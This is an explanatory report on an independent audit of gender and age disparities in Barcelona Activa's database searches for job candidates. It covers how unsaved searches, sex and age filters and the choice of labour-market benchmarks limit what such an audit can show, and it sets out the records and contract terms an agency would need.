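# Auditing AI-assisted candidate search and shortlisting in a public employment agency

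## The agency, the search platform and the independent audit

A public employment agency helps job seekers find work and employers fill vacancies. Helping employers fill vacancies is called labour intermediation. *Intermediació laboral per a empreses*, from Catalonia's employment service, the Servei Públic d'Ocupació de Catalunya, defines it as handling employers' job offers and supplying them with candidates from the service's register of job seekers. Some agencies now do this with commercial recruitment software. The process is semi-automated: a member of staff uses the software to search, filter or rank profiles in a database, then decides which candidates' details go to the employer.

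In *Applied and Filtered* (August 2026), Gemma Galdón-Clavell audited one of these services, run by the Barcelona city agency Barcelona Activa, for unequal outcomes between groups of job seekers. To her knowledge, this is the first independent fairness audit to follow a public agency's semi-automated hiring system from end to end.

### Searching a register of job seekers

An employer sends the agency a vacancy with a description, requirements and working conditions. An agency employee, the analyst, turns the requirements into a search, reads the profiles that come back and draws up a shortlist. The employer then interviews and decides.

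In their January 2025 survey, *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues class this kind of searching as "sourcing", the stage that produces a pool of candidates. "Screening" comes later, when an employer narrows an existing pool, for example with questionnaires, games or recorded video interviews. They add that the boundary is flexible, since software that reads CVs can be used at either stage.

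An employer that screens applications has a record of everyone who applied, so an auditor can compare the people who passed with those who didn't. But a job seeker who never comes up in a database search hasn't applied for anything, receives no rejection and may not know that the vacancy existed. Unless the agency saves the search and its results, nobody can count the people it passed over. Whether a search finds someone also depends heavily on how their profile is written. In *¿Buscas trabajo?*, a leaflet for a training session, Barcelona Activa invites job seekers to upload a CV and strengthen their profile so that its staff will find them.

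Filling a vacancy this way also differs from scoring unemployed people for support. An algorithm at Austria's public employment service (AMS) did the latter, and according to Galdón-Clavell, it sorted people into three tiers using variables that included gender and care obligations.

### Barcelona Activa and TalentClue

Barcelona Activa is the economic development agency of Barcelona City Council. According to its 2025 tender notice, *Suministro de licencias software y hardware de diferentes plataformas*, it is legally a public company controlled by a local authority. Its recruitment service is modest in size. In 2024 the service helped bring about 973 hires and placed 212 interns, Barcelona Activa reported in *The Talent Management service promotes connections between companies and professionals in Barcelona* (2025). The service worked with more than 400 organisations that year and had over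 90,400 applications in its database.

Employers pay nothing, but the 2026 rules in Barcelona Activa's *Protocolo para la gestión de las ofertas* require a vacancy to be real, be in the metropolitan area, pay at least the rate in the relevant collective agreement and contain nothing discriminatory. Staff first search the agency's own registers and may look elsewhere if they need to. Before sending anyone's CV, they tell the person about the vacancy, check suitability, interest and availability, and record consent. Employers must report how the selection ended, and those that don't may be barred from posting new offers for three months. These rules postdate the audited records, and Galdón-Clavell found that the agency did not systematically collect outcomes after the shortlist.

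Database search is the main route to a job through the agency, but Barcelona Activa's *Access to job offers*, a page for job seekers, describes two others, recruitment events and website offers that people sign up for themselves. Galdón-Clavell describes the search route but does not specify whether the records also include sign-ups. This matters because people who sign up have chosen the vacancy, unlike those found through a search. One chart in the paper divides vacancies by the salary of the role "applied to", which suggests that sign-ups are included, but the text argues that candidates do not select the vacancies they are matched to.

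A second ambiguity concerns the status "discarded" in the audited records. On the same page for job seekers, Barcelona Activa says that someone who turns down an offer will "be discarded" from the selection process for that offer but stay eligible for others. If staff used the status for refusals as well as rejections, the discard figures mix candidates' decisions with analysts' decisions.

TalentClue supplies the search platform. According to Talent Clue's *Our mission*, the platform dates to 2013 and the company has belonged to the European software group Beetween since 2025. It sells to human resources departments generally, and a public agency is one of many clients. An analyst at Barcelona Activa can filter profiles by fields such as age, gender, education, experience and location, search the free text, combine criteria with logical operators and choose how to sort the results.

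The platform may look for exact words, accept near matches, compare meanings or combine these methods. The vendor does not disclose its matching method, the weights or any fairness tests it may have run, and neither the agency nor the auditor saw them. The audit therefore cannot establish whether these searches used any machine learning. TalentClue now advertises "advanced artificial intelligence", and in April 2025 Barcelona City Council (2025) announced a new employment website with an AI-based assistant, but both are more recent than the records.

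### The audit's records, scope and design

The records run from September 2017 to September 2022 and contain about 497,000 pipeline entries. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy. The total is not the number of job seekers, because someone who comes up for thirty vacancies accounts for thirty entries.

An entry can hold the candidate's declared sex (man, woman, or non-binary/other), age, country of origin and education level, as well as the job's sector, its salary band and whether it is full-time. Its status is registered, matched, shortlisted, hired or discarded. "Shortlisted" means that the analyst chose the candidate, and "hired" that the candidate was recorded as getting the job. Galdón-Clavell also reports how many candidates the agency forwarded to the employer. The records have no fields for skills, work experience or qualifications beyond education level, so she could not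 compare men and women who were equally suited to a job.

She examined only bias and fairness, a limit she attributes to the funding conditions. Her auditing firm, Eticas, maintains a risk taxonomy with twelve categories. A preliminary review flagged privacy and governance as worth following up, but the audit did not measure them or evaluate reliability. An audit with this scope would not detect a search tool that treats men and women alike but is poor at finding suitable people.

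Galdón-Clavell first mapped the workflow as seven stages, from the arrival of a vacancy to the handover to the employer, and looked for points where bias could enter. She then divided the quantitative work into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, lists the same phases for the project's auditing framework in *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation*. The terms come from machine learning, where in-processing usually refers to training a model. They fit loosely here because the auditor had no model to inspect and worked from the system's output.

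The first part compares the gender, age and region of origin of the candidates in the pool with those of Barcelona's active labour force, as recorded in Spain's labour force survey for 2019 to 2021. A group that is common in the city but scarce in the pool is underrepresented before any analyst runs a search. The comparison is rough because the active labour force includes people who have jobs and don't want help finding another, so some mismatch would appear even if the agency reached every unemployed person in the city.

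The audit next examines selection. For each step in the pipeline, it calculates the share of candidates in each group who pass to the next stage and compares the groups. It then repeats the comparison within categories such as sector, salary band, contract type, education level and age group. This stratified analysis tests whether a gap remains among candidates in the same category. If women and men were in the pool for different kinds of job, for example, an overall gap might disappear within each sector. The audit also examines combinations, such as sex and age, where the groups are large enough.

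Galdón-Clavell preferred stratification to multivariate regression, a statistical model that adjusts for several factors at once. She argues that stratified results are easier for non-specialists to read and for an agency to act on, and that the records hold too few variables for a regression to be of much use. The first two reasons are sound, but the third is weaker. A regression would have lacked data on experience, but it could have held sector, salary and year constant together, whereas stratifying by one factor leaves the others free to vary.

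The last part follows the shortlisting rates of men and women year by year from 2017 to 2022. If the gap between them changes, an audit of one year is a poor guide to the others. This part covers less than its name suggests, because the agency had no employer outcomes to analyse.

### Selection rate, impact ratio and the four-fifths benchmark

The selection rate is the share of a group that passes from one stage to the next. Suppose searches for warehouse jobs return 200 entries for women and 250 for men, and the analysts shortlist 18 of the women's entries and 30 of the men's.

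| | Entries returned | Shortlisted | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 18 | 9% |
| Men | 250 | 30 | 12% |

The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of a reference group, usually the group with the highest rate, so a value of 1 means equal rates. For the women, the ratio is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. Galdón-Clavell calls the same quantity the disparate impact ratio.

The four-fifths benchmark flags any ratio below 0.80 for closer examination, which would include the warehouse jobs. It is a rule of thumb from guidelines that US regulators issued in 1978. Galdón-Clavell expressly treats it as a benchmark rather than a legal determination, and notes that EU and Spanish law contain no equivalent threshold.

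In the invented case, two more women on the shortlist would lift the ratio from 0.75 to 0.83, past the benchmark. With numbers this small, a gap as large as the one in the table would occur by luck about three times in ten even if every entry had the same chance of being shortlisted. With ten times as many entries and the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.75, but luck would be a very poor explanation for the gap. The audit therefore gives group sizes and significance tests along with its ratios. The ratio also depends on which outcome is compared. Analysts left out 91% of the women's entries and 88% of the men's, and the ratio of those two figures is 1.03, which makes the gap look negligible.

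### Unequal outcomes, discrimination and cause

An impact ratio of 0.75 means that two groups fared differently, but whether anyone discriminated is a separate legal question. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a characteristic such as sex or age. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough reason. Barcelona Activa warns companies of fines between €6,251 and €187,515 for the kinds of discrimination that Spanish labour law ranks as very serious.

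Suppose the warehouse employers asked for a forklift licence, and fewer women than men in the pool held one. The resulting gap in shortlisting rates may be lawful if the work involves driving a forklift, but the same gap may be indirect discrimination if the employers copied the requirement from an old advertisement. Equal rates also prove little, because analysts could mark women down and still shortlist them as often as men if the women in the pool were better qualified.

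The gap might come from the mix of people in the pool, the platform's filtering or the analyst's choices, and Galdón-Clavell concludes that her data cannot separate these causes. Fabris and colleagues explain that direct discrimination is hard to prove because someone has to vary the sensitive attribute while holding everything else as constant as possible. Researchers have done this by sending employers applications that are identical except for the applicant's apparent race, and found that black applicants heard back less often, but an agency's working records contain no such matched pairs.

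In the section on limitations, Galdón-Clavell presents the disparities as evidence of "differential outcomes and potential fairness risks". Elsewhere the paper makes stronger claims, for instance that a gap in full-time jobs cannot come from candidates' preferences because analysts do the matching. That inference holds only if the records contain no sign-ups and candidates' preferences play no part in the matching, and the paper doesn't establish either condition.

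### What "independent" means here

An independent audit is carried out by a party that neither built nor runs the system. Eticas qualifies because it has no role in TalentClue's software or the agency's service. Questions remain, however, about who paid for the audit, who gave the auditor access and who stands to gain.

The money came from FINDHR, an EU-funded research project on discrimination in algorithmic hiring. CORDIS's *Dealing with discrimination in algorithmic hiring* lists Eticas itself as a member of the project's consortium, which Universitat Pompeu Fabra coordinated. Galdón-Clavell thanks Carlos Castillo, a researcher at that university, for making the collaboration with Barcelona Activa possible, and thanks the agency for cooperating throughout.

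Cooperation gave Eticas access to five years of operational records, which an outsider could hardly have obtained. Eticas also audits systems without their owners' help, and Computer Weekly has reported on these "adversarial audits". FINDHR ran from November 2022 to January 2026, according to *Project "FINDHR"* (2022), a page that AlgorithmWatch, a consortium partner, has since updated. The audited Barcelona records end two months before the project began, so analysts could not have changed their habits because FINDHR's auditors were watching. The timing also meant that the auditor could not ask them to start saving their searches.

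Eticas also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells AI bias audits, according to IAPP's *A new association wants to professionalize the AI auditing industry*, in which Galdón-Clavell speaks for the new association. The software marketplace G2 lists Eticas's algorithm audits, impact assessments and compliance services in *Eticas.AI Reviews*. Sngular, a business partner, advertises joint work in *Responsible AI* that extends to "developing, supervising, evaluating and auditing" algorithms in high-risk settings. Supervision is close to the continuous fairness monitoring that the Barcelona paper recommends agencies carry out with support from "independent evaluation providers". The paper also recommends that agencies keep commissioning independent audits.

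This bears on the recommendation, which would enlarge the market in which the author's firm works, but it doesn't change the counts in the records. There is good reason to keep monitoring a gap that shifts from year to year. Galdón-Clavell places that duty on the agency, and an agency that already records sex and shortlisting status could calculate the yearly rates with its own staff.

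## Documents and interviews: what happens at each stage and what leaves no record

Yearly shortlisting rates can show a gap between women and men, but not where in the process it arose. To find out, an auditor has to know what staff and software do between the arrival of a vacancy and the choice of a candidate, and which of those steps leave records. Rules, contracts and manuals describe how the work should be done. Interviews with staff can show how it is actually done, for example whether analysts read past the first page of results. Neither the documents nor the interviews can recover an unsaved search from 2019.

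Galdón-Clavell divides Barcelona Activa's work into seven stages: receipt of the vacancy, assignment to an analyst, choice of keywords and filters, platform search, returned profiles, shortlisting, and handover to the employer. She describes no interviews with analysts and does not say whether her account rests on written procedures, staff members' descriptions or her own observation. The agency's published rules and TalentClue's user manual add detail, but the rules are newer than the audited records. The manual is undated and describes the product in general, so the version Barcelona Activa used between 2017 and 2022 may have differed.

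### From the vacancy to the search terms

Imagine that in 2019 a logistics company asks the agency for an *encargado de almacén* (warehouse supervisor) with five years' experience, to work full-time for €21,000 a year. The vacancy and all its figures are fictional.

The employer makes the decisions at this stage, and both the title and the experience requirement could disadvantage women. *Encargado* is the masculine form, and a woman who has done the job would probably call herself an *encargada*. Requiring five years' experience may rule out more women than men if women moved into warehouse supervision later or took breaks to care for children. Galdón-Clavell lists both problems among the risks at this stage, along with low pay for part-time roles.

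The audited records preserve the vacancy's sector, salary band and hours, but the audit lists no field for its wording or requirements. It also found no documented procedure for reviewing what employers ask for. The agency now publishes conditions for vacancies in Barcelona Activa's *Protocol for job offer management*, whose wage figures date from 2024. Staff tell an employer whether they accept the vacancy and explain any refusal. They may also advise on pay, which must not fall below the ranges in the agency's own salary study. If staff saved their refusals and corrections, an auditor could count how often they challenge a requirement. But the protocol bans discrimination without explaining how to recognise it, and an inflated experience requirement is much easier to miss than an explicit one such as "men under 40".

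The agency then assigns the vacancy to a single analyst. One analyst might count only years spent supervising as relevant experience, while another accepts any warehouse work, and that choice changes who qualifies. Galdón-Clavell found no mechanism for comparing analysts' decisions, and the fields she lists include no code identifying the analyst. Such a code would be useful only if the auditor also knew how the agency assigns vacancies. If each vacancy goes to whoever is free, different results for similar jobs probably reflect the analysts' habits, but if one analyst handles warehouses and another care homes, the differences may reflect the jobs. A short interview with the team's manager could establish how vacancies are assigned.

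The analyst now turns the request into a query, perhaps the words *encargado* and *almacén* with a location filter. According to Talent Clue's *Know the Screener Search Tool*, a keyword search can cover everything the platform holds on a candidate or only the main CV. A supervisor who filled in her profile carefully but uploaded an old CV might appear only in the wider search. The manual also describes a field where staff record the kind of work they think a candidate could do, "based on your criteria, not theirs". If a colleague had filed her under office work, a search for warehouse work in that field would miss her too.

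Galdón-Clavell found no record of the keywords for any vacancy, and no standard vocabulary for analysts to use. Nobody recorded which filters the analysts used either. The manual describes named, reusable sets of filters, so analysts may have saved a few. But a saved set shows only that someone planned to repeat a search, and that may not be the search that filled the supervisor's job.

### The search and the people it leaves out

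Within the limits of the query, the platform determines which profiles appear and in what order. A search for *encargado* misses every woman who wrote only *encargada* if the platform matches exact words, but it may find both forms if the platform accepts near matches or compares meanings. The order matters because an analyst who reads only the top thirty profiles has in effect let the platform select them.

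Galdón-Clavell warns in her table of risks that systems trained on past hiring reproduce its biases. The warning may not apply to TalentClue's search, since nobody has established that it learned from past hiring. A plain word match could exclude the women in this example without any training data.

Suppose the database holds 165 people who could do the supervisor's job, the platform matches exact words, and the analyst shortlists twelve of the people the platform returns.

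| | Suitable people in the database | Returned by the search | Shortlisted | Share of returned | Share of suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 3.3% |
| Men | 105 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 9.5% |

An auditor who sees only the returned profiles calculates an impact ratio of 1 and finds no disparity. The ratio is 0.35 when calculated over everyone suitable. The entire disparity arose in the search, and the agency has no record of the people the search excluded.

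The analyst may have briefly had that information on screen. Talent Clue describes a coloured bar with a section for each filter. The bar turns partly red as the user adds filters, and the user can click on a section to see whom that filter removed. If Barcelona's version had this bar, analysts could have inspected the excluded group, which Galdón-Clavell describes as invisible to the agency, but the information would have disappeared when they closed the search. Running the old query again wouldn't recover it, because people have since joined, left and rewritten their profiles, and the software may have changed.

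Galdón-Clavell does not explain which action created a pipeline entry, so it is also unclear whether every returned profile became one. Talent Clue's *Adding candidate to a job vs Inviting candidate to a job* describes two ways to attach someone from the database to a vacancy. The user can add the person directly, which sends no automatic message, or invite the person to apply. A profile that the analyst scrolls past may therefore leave no entry. If Barcelona's records worked this way, the "matched" candidates were people whom an analyst had already picked out, and the data begin only after that first human choice. With invitations, a difference between men and women may also reflect the candidates' own decisions, for example if fewer women than men accept invitations for a job with night shifts.

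Interviews with job seekers can supply a little of the missing information. Researchers in FINDHR, the EU project that funded the audit, held discussions with people from underrepresented groups in seven European countries, though not in Spain. AlgorithmWatch's *How to Reduce Discrimination when Using Algorithms in Recruitment* (2022) reports that some participants changed their names to sound "more Western" or played down their experience to avoid seeming overqualified. Such accounts help explain why a profile contains the words it does. But a woman whom the search for an *encargado* missed can't describe that search, because she never heard about the job.

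### The shortlist and the handover

The analyst reads the 120 profiles and decides whom to shortlist. A gap can arise here if, for example, the analyst interprets a career break as a lack of commitment. According to Talent Clue's *Introduction to the database*, the candidate list shows each person's name, age, last job, education and location. A name usually reveals sex and may suggest origin, so the analyst can learn a candidate's age, sex and possibly origin without applying a filter. The same page describes an option to hide people by status, including discarded candidates. If this includes people discarded for earlier vacancies, one rejection could keep a person out of later searches.

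Galdón-Clavell found no written criteria for this review and no record of why an analyst included or excluded anyone. The software may have allowed analysts to record their reasons. Talent Clue's *Job Management* explains how to move or discard a candidate with a single click and how to write notes about the candidate. The search tool has fields for why a candidate was discarded and whether anyone has read the CV. An auditor should ask whether Barcelona's version had these fields and whether analysts left them blank. If both are true, the agency could start recording reasons by changing its instructions to staff.

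The status "discarded" could cover an analyst's judgement, an automatic rule or a candidate's refusal. The agency may have used it for people who turned down an offer. According to the same manual page, the platform can also automatically discard applicants who give the wrong answer to a "killer question", such as whether they hold a licence, and it places them in the same folder as those whom a person rejected. Users can reverse a discard, and a file that holds only the latest status would not show the reversal.

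Written reasons may not show why an analyst made a decision, because the analyst can supply an acceptable explanation afterwards. A specific reason such as "no forklift licence" is still useful because an auditor can check it against the profile and see whether the analyst applied it equally to men and women, which isn't possible with "not a good fit".

At the handover, the decision passes to the employer, and the audited records contain no systematic account of what employers did. The current rules require employers to report back, but also to delete or return candidates' data once they no longer need it. An auditor may find years later that the employer has no data left, so the agency has to collect the outcome soon after the handover. Barcelona Activa may also agree to support an employer through the whole selection process, in which case its staff could influence decisions after the handover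 that are shown as the employer's in the seven-stage map.

### Sex and age filters and the agency's stated rule

Besides sex and age, Talent Clue lists filters for nationality, country of birth and disability level. The basic search also has a field for honorifics such as Mr and Mrs, which gives users a second way to select by sex. The manual's example of a saved set of filters combines age, country, nationality and academic degree. This is only a demonstration, but it presents age and nationality as ordinary search criteria.

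Barcelona Activa's page for job seekers says that the agency does not handle vacancies with age or gender criteria, except where age matters for a hiring subsidy, as with subsidies for employing people under 30. The page carries a 2023 copyright date, so the rule may not have applied in the same form during the audited years. The rule covers which vacancies the agency accepts, but not what analysts may enter in a search. Even if the agency turned away every employer who asked for a man, an analyst could still filter for men because the last three supervisors were men.

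Shortlists can't show whether analysts filtered candidates by sex or age. If every entry for the supervisor's job belongs to a man under 45, filters could explain it, but so might an exact match on the masculine *encargado* in a database of mostly younger people. If analysts selected men for warehouses and women for care homes, the combined rates could still look balanced. Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the audited records, and an age filter is only one of several possible explanations. Asking analysts wouldn't settle the question either, since they may not remember a search from years ago and have good reason not to admit to a forbidden one.

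The auditor could test directly whether analysts followed the rule only with a log of the filters they used, and the log would have to identify the vacancy. An upper age limit of 30 follows the rule if the vacancy carries a youth subsidy and breaks it otherwise. The auditor would need to know which vacancies had subsidies, and Galdón-Clavell lists no field for this. The log should also show which search led to the shortlist, because an analyst might apply the sex filter just to count the women in the results. A log with no age or sex filters would show that analysts had not used them, but they could still have chosen candidates by the names and ages on the screen.

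The filters are hard to remove because, as Talent Clue explains, they correspond to the fields on the application form. An agency has to ask for sex and age if it wants to monitor equal treatment, but once the form includes them, they can become search criteria. The agency therefore needs to keep demographic data available for monitoring but inaccessible to the analysts. In *Just hiring! How to counter discrimination in AI-assisted recruiting within your organisation*, a toolkit for HR professionals, FINDHR proposes secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several organisations calculate a joint result, such as selection rates by sex, without showing one another the individual records.

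### What queries, code and organisational records can reveal

The agency is accountable to job seekers for the results of its searches, but only the vendor knows how those searches work. The vendor doesn't know why an analyst passed someone over or whom the employer hired, so a full audit needs information from both. Galdón-Clavell does not report whether anyone asked TalentClue if its servers had kept traces of old searches, as web platforms sometimes do for technical reasons.

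Researchers distinguish several levels of access to a system. With black-box access, an auditor can enter inputs and observe the outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can inspect the system's inner workings, such as the weights of a trained model. "Outside-the-box" access provides information about how people built and use the system, including documentation, data and internal test results. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need white-box and outside-the-box access as well as black-box access.

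A paper from later the same year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), argues for black-box access as the minimum. This access gives auditors concrete evidence about the particular system, lets them repeat queries easily, and doesn't require them to understand the mechanism. It also carries less risk than deeper access. The two papers' positions are compatible because the minimum may not be enough, and the later paper leaves open when an auditor needs more.

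An auditor could run a simple black-box test of TalentClue by creating two fictional profiles that differ only in the words *encargado* and *encargada*, then searching for the masculine form. If only one profile came back, the platform would have failed to treat the two forms as equivalent, at least for that search. Galdón-Clavell reports no such test. She had records of past outcomes but not the queries behind them, so she had less than black-box access to the search tool.

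Such a test would not reveal which words analysts typed in 2019, and today's software may behave differently from the version they used. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice. This is reasonable for a search tool that receives the same query under the same conditions. But in a semi-automated process a person chooses the query, so the auditor also needs the queries analysts actually used.

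With access to the code, an auditor could see why a profile came last. The auditor could also find rules that a handful of tests might miss, such as one that ranks profiles lower if they haven't been updated recently, which might hurt people returning from parental leave. But much of Casper and colleagues' argument concerns trained models, where inner access lets auditors mount stronger attacks or retrain the model to see what it can do. If TalentClue only matches words, its synonym list and default sort order would probably be more useful to an auditor than most of its code.

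Galdón-Clavell presents her audit as showing the value of outside-the-box access. The agency's five years of records support that description, but outside-the-box access also includes the vendor's documentation and test results, and she received neither.

### The minimum data request

To find the stage where a disparity arises, an auditor needs at least one record from every stage. Each record should carry coded numbers for the candidate and the vacancy so that the auditor can link the records. The candidate's number must identify the person, not the profile, because one person may have several profiles. Talent Clue's *Candidates Database*, the contents page for that part of the manual, lists a section on duplicate people.

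| Stage | Record needed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Original vacancy text, later edits, subsidy conditions, and any refusal with its reason | Did the requirements narrow the field before anyone searched? |
| Assignment | Coded analyst number and the rule for sharing out vacancies | Do similar vacancies end differently with different analysts? |
| Keywords and filters | Every search, with its terms, filters, time and vacancy number | Which words did analysts use, and did they select by sex or age? |
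| Platform search | Software version, settings, sort order, matching documentation and the vendor's tests | Would an equivalent profile in different words have come up? |
| Returned profiles | Candidate numbers in the order shown, which profiles the analyst opened, and a dated copy of the database | Whom did the search leave out, and whom did the analyst never read? |
| Shortlisting | Each decision, its reason, and whether the candidate, an analyst or an automatic rule made it | Did analysts apply the same criteria to every group? |
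| Handover | Names sent (in coded form), date and the employer's answer | Does the gap grow or shrink after the agency's part ends? |

If an agency can start with only one improvement, it should save each search with its results. Staff may still find an old vacancy text in an email archive, but nobody can reliably rebuild a search. A list of 500 candidate numbers takes up only a few kilobytes. The agency does not need to save the excluded profiles separately each time, because Talent Clue lists an Excel download of the database. With regular copies, an auditor could estimate who was available at the time and subtract those who appeared in the results. Daily copies would make this estimate more accurate than monthly ones, but they would also multiply the personal data in storage. The agency should remove names and contact details from the copies and set a deletion date.

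According to CORDIS's summary, FINDHR's auditing framework instead groups the work into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. The database copies in the table belong to the first phase, the search results to the second, and the decisions and outcomes to the third. The employer's wording and the analyst's keywords fit less easily, because they are neither data about candidates nor part of the software. The phases help auditors choose a statistical test, but arranging the request by stage makes it clearer who has to supply each record.

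The project also produced an Equality Monitoring Protocol, which AlgorithmWatch describes as a way to continuously check recruitment systems in use for discriminatory outcomes. The table is closer to that protocol than to a one-off audit, because most of these records exist only if someone starts collecting them in advance.

### What a procurement contract must contain

Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies require access to documentation, operational data and evaluation results before they deploy a system. A contract has to be more specific, because a vendor could satisfy a clause about "operational data" with a spreadsheet of shortlisted candidates.

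The contract should require the vendor to log every search and its results automatically, and to let the agency export the logs in a common file format. It should also set a retention period. The Barcelona audit covers five years and came out almost four years after the last entry, so logs deleted after twelve months would have been useless to it. The agency should keep its right to the logs if it changes vendors.

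Another clause should require the vendor to explain which fields the search reads, how it matches words and how it orders the results. The vendor should date every change so that an auditor can tell which version handled a given search. *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests that buyers ask developers which demographic groups they trained a model on, whether they have found any underlying bias, and what fairness testing they have done. The guidance has no legal force in Barcelona, but the questions would be just as useful there. A vendor that has run no tests should have to say so in writing.

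Buyers can also run their own trials, as the ICO suggests. The contract should therefore give the agency and its auditor a separate copy of the platform with fictional profiles, so that the trials don't affect real candidates. It should also let the agency switch off the filters for sex, honorific and nationality, and make the age filter available only with a subsidy reference. FINDHR's *Just Hiring! How to counter discrimination in AI-powered software for recruitment*, which addresses developers, recommends showing less personal information on screen and showing it later in the process. An agency could require in its specification that the first list omit names and ages.

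Vendors may object that some of this would expose trade secrets. That concern is fair for the weights in a ranking formula, which a confidentiality agreement with the auditor can protect, but it does not justify withholding a list of the agency's own searches. Analysts have a stronger objection, since detailed logs would let managers measure how fast each of them works. The agency can reduce that risk by replacing analysts' names with codes and using the logs only for fairness checks.

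A city agency is a small customer with limited bargaining power, and it has the most influence before it signs a contract. Vendors would find it harder to refuse if several agencies published the same terms. Legal duties to keep logs may eventually help, but an agency can't assume they will cover an ordinary keyword search.

The agency can obtain some of the missing records without relying on the vendor. It can keep the original vacancy texts, require analysts to give a reason for each rejection, and follow up with employers to get results under its existing contract.

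## Who is in the records and who is missing

A complete search log would show whom analysts passed over, but only among people with a profile in the database. To learn whether the agency reaches the people it exists to serve, an auditor has to compare its candidate pool with a reference population counted by an outside source. For Barcelona Activa, Galdón-Clavell chose the active labour force as the reference population. Women make up 51.5% of the agency's pool and 47.6% of the active labour force, so their share of the pool is 3.9 percentage points higher.

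She concludes that the balance of women and men in the pool matches the labour market, but the labour force survey counts people, while the pool figure appears to count pipeline entries. If 100 women each came up for six vacancies and 100 men each came up for four, women would hold 60% of the entries but make up half of the people. An auditor with coded candidate numbers could report women's share of both entries and people, and a difference between the two would show that one group comes up for vacancies more often.

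### Choosing the reference population

The 47.6% may also describe a larger area than the city. Galdón-Clavell refers to Barcelona's labour force, but her age chart is captioned as Catalonia and the note to her sector chart refers to Barcelona province. Women's share is higher in the city's statistics, published in Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Dades bàsiques del món laboral a Barcelona. 2021* (2022). The table also includes a figure for the metropolitan area, from its governing authority, AMB, and a figure for people registered as unemployed in the city, from Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Atur registrat, desembre 2021* (2022).

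| Reference population | Women's share | Pool (51.5%) minus this share |
|---|---|---|
| Labour force as used in the audit, 2019–2021 | 47.6% | +3.9 points |
| City labour force, end of 2019 | 48.5% | +3.0 |
| City labour force, end of 2020 | 50.4% | +1.1 |
| City labour force, end of 2021 | 51.7% | −0.2 |
| Metropolitan labour force, September 2021 | 49.2% | +2.3 |
| City's registered unemployed, December 2021 | 55.1% | −3.6 |

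None of these gaps is large, and there is no sign of a large shortage of women in the pool. But their share looks slightly too high or slightly too low depending on the benchmark.

The city's labour force is a poor proxy for an employment agency's clients, because 772,200 of its 826,600 members already had jobs at the end of 2021. The registered unemployed are much closer to the people the service is for, and they are considerably older. Of the 63,383 people registered in December 2021, 2,432 (4%) were under 25, 23,727 (37%) were between 25 and 44, and 37,224 (59%) were 45 or over. A pool that had the same age distribution as the labour force would therefore underrepresent older job seekers.

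The register includes some people who sign on because their benefits depend on it and have little hope of finding work, and it misses others who look for a job without registering. It also leaves out people who have a job and want a different one. At the end of 2021, the city counted 25,027 registered job seekers who were not unemployed, and an auditor could add them. But the count was 153,609 a year earlier, probably because of pandemic furloughs, and most furloughed workers were presumably waiting to return to their old jobs.

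Another possible source is the survey's own estimate of unemployment, but it is unstable for a single city. By that estimate, women's share of Barcelona's unemployed was 55% at the end of 2018, 45% a year later and 57% at the end of 2021. On the register, it stayed between 53% and 55% every December from 2017 to 2021. Much of the swing in the survey estimate is probably sampling noise, since a household survey finds few unemployed people in any one city.

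For an agency like Barcelona Activa, the registered unemployed are a better main benchmark than the labour force, which can serve as a check. The auditor should compare year by year because the register rose from 69,047 people at the end of 2019 to 93,842 at the end of 2020, then fell to 63,383. People who lost their jobs in the pandemic may also have differed from those who were out of work before it.

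### Women and men by sector

Within sectors the differences are much larger. Women's share of the pool is 26.0 percentage points below their share of the labour force in Real Estate and Architecture, and 16.1 points below it in Engineering and Automotive. It is 22.6 points above their labour force share in Logistics and Trading, 18.2 above in Fashion and Apparel, and 15.2 above in Human Resources.

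The subtraction has already removed the existing division of men's and women's work in Spain, although Galdón-Clavell writes that this clustering fits that division. A pool that copied the labour market would show a difference of zero in every sector, however segregated the market was. Women are scarcer in the pool than in the sector's workforce for Engineering and Automotive, and more common for Logistics and Trading.

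Some of these differences may come from the sector labels. Galdón-Clavell matched each of the platform's sectors to the closest one in the survey and calls the matches approximate. The standard industrial classification separates transport and storage from shops and wholesalers, and transport and storage employs far fewer women. If she compared the platform's Logistics and Trading category with transport alone, the shop assistants in that category would increase the difference. An audit should publish its list of matches so that readers can check this.

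The kind of vacancy matters too. An architecture practice hiring a site supervisor and one hiring a receptionist are in the same sector, but the agency may receive many more vacancies of one kind than of the other.

### Nobody aged 55 or over

People aged 55 or over make up 15.6% of the labour force in the audit's benchmark, but none appeared at any stage of the pipeline. The gap is about twice as large when measured against the registered unemployed. In 2022, AMB counted 22,490 registered unemployed people aged 55 to 59 in the metropolitan area and 24,048 aged 60 or over, together about 32% of the total.

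Galdón-Clavell calls age-related exclusion "evident" in her abstract. She is more careful in her results section, where she offers three explanations, each of which would leave no older people in the data: the agency failed to register them, search practices or employers' requirements excluded them, or a cut in the data removed them.

The records contain no entries for anyone aged 55 or over, which suggests a cause other than prejudice or poor outreach, since those usually leave a few people in. If one entry in a thousand had belonged to someone in that age group, there would be about 500 such entries. Analysts could have caused a complete absence only if every one of them had applied the same age limit in every search for five years. A fixed setting in the software could more easily have caused it.

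The explanation that the missing group failed to register has a different problem. A candidate who was 53 in September 2017 turned 55 in 2019, so people already in the database would have aged into the missing group. They would be absent from it only if the platform stored their age at registration and never updated it, or if they all left before reaching that age.

It would also be a strange failure for Barcelona Activa, whose 2019 action plan gives priority to several groups, including people over 45 who have been out of work for a long time. Some older job seekers may have gone instead to Làbora, a city programme for people referred by social services, which offers employers its own candidate pool. Its typical participant is a woman over 45, according to the programme's report for 2019 from Ajuntament de Barcelona. But Làbora saw about 6,000 people that year, too few to account for the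 absence of every older job seeker in the city.

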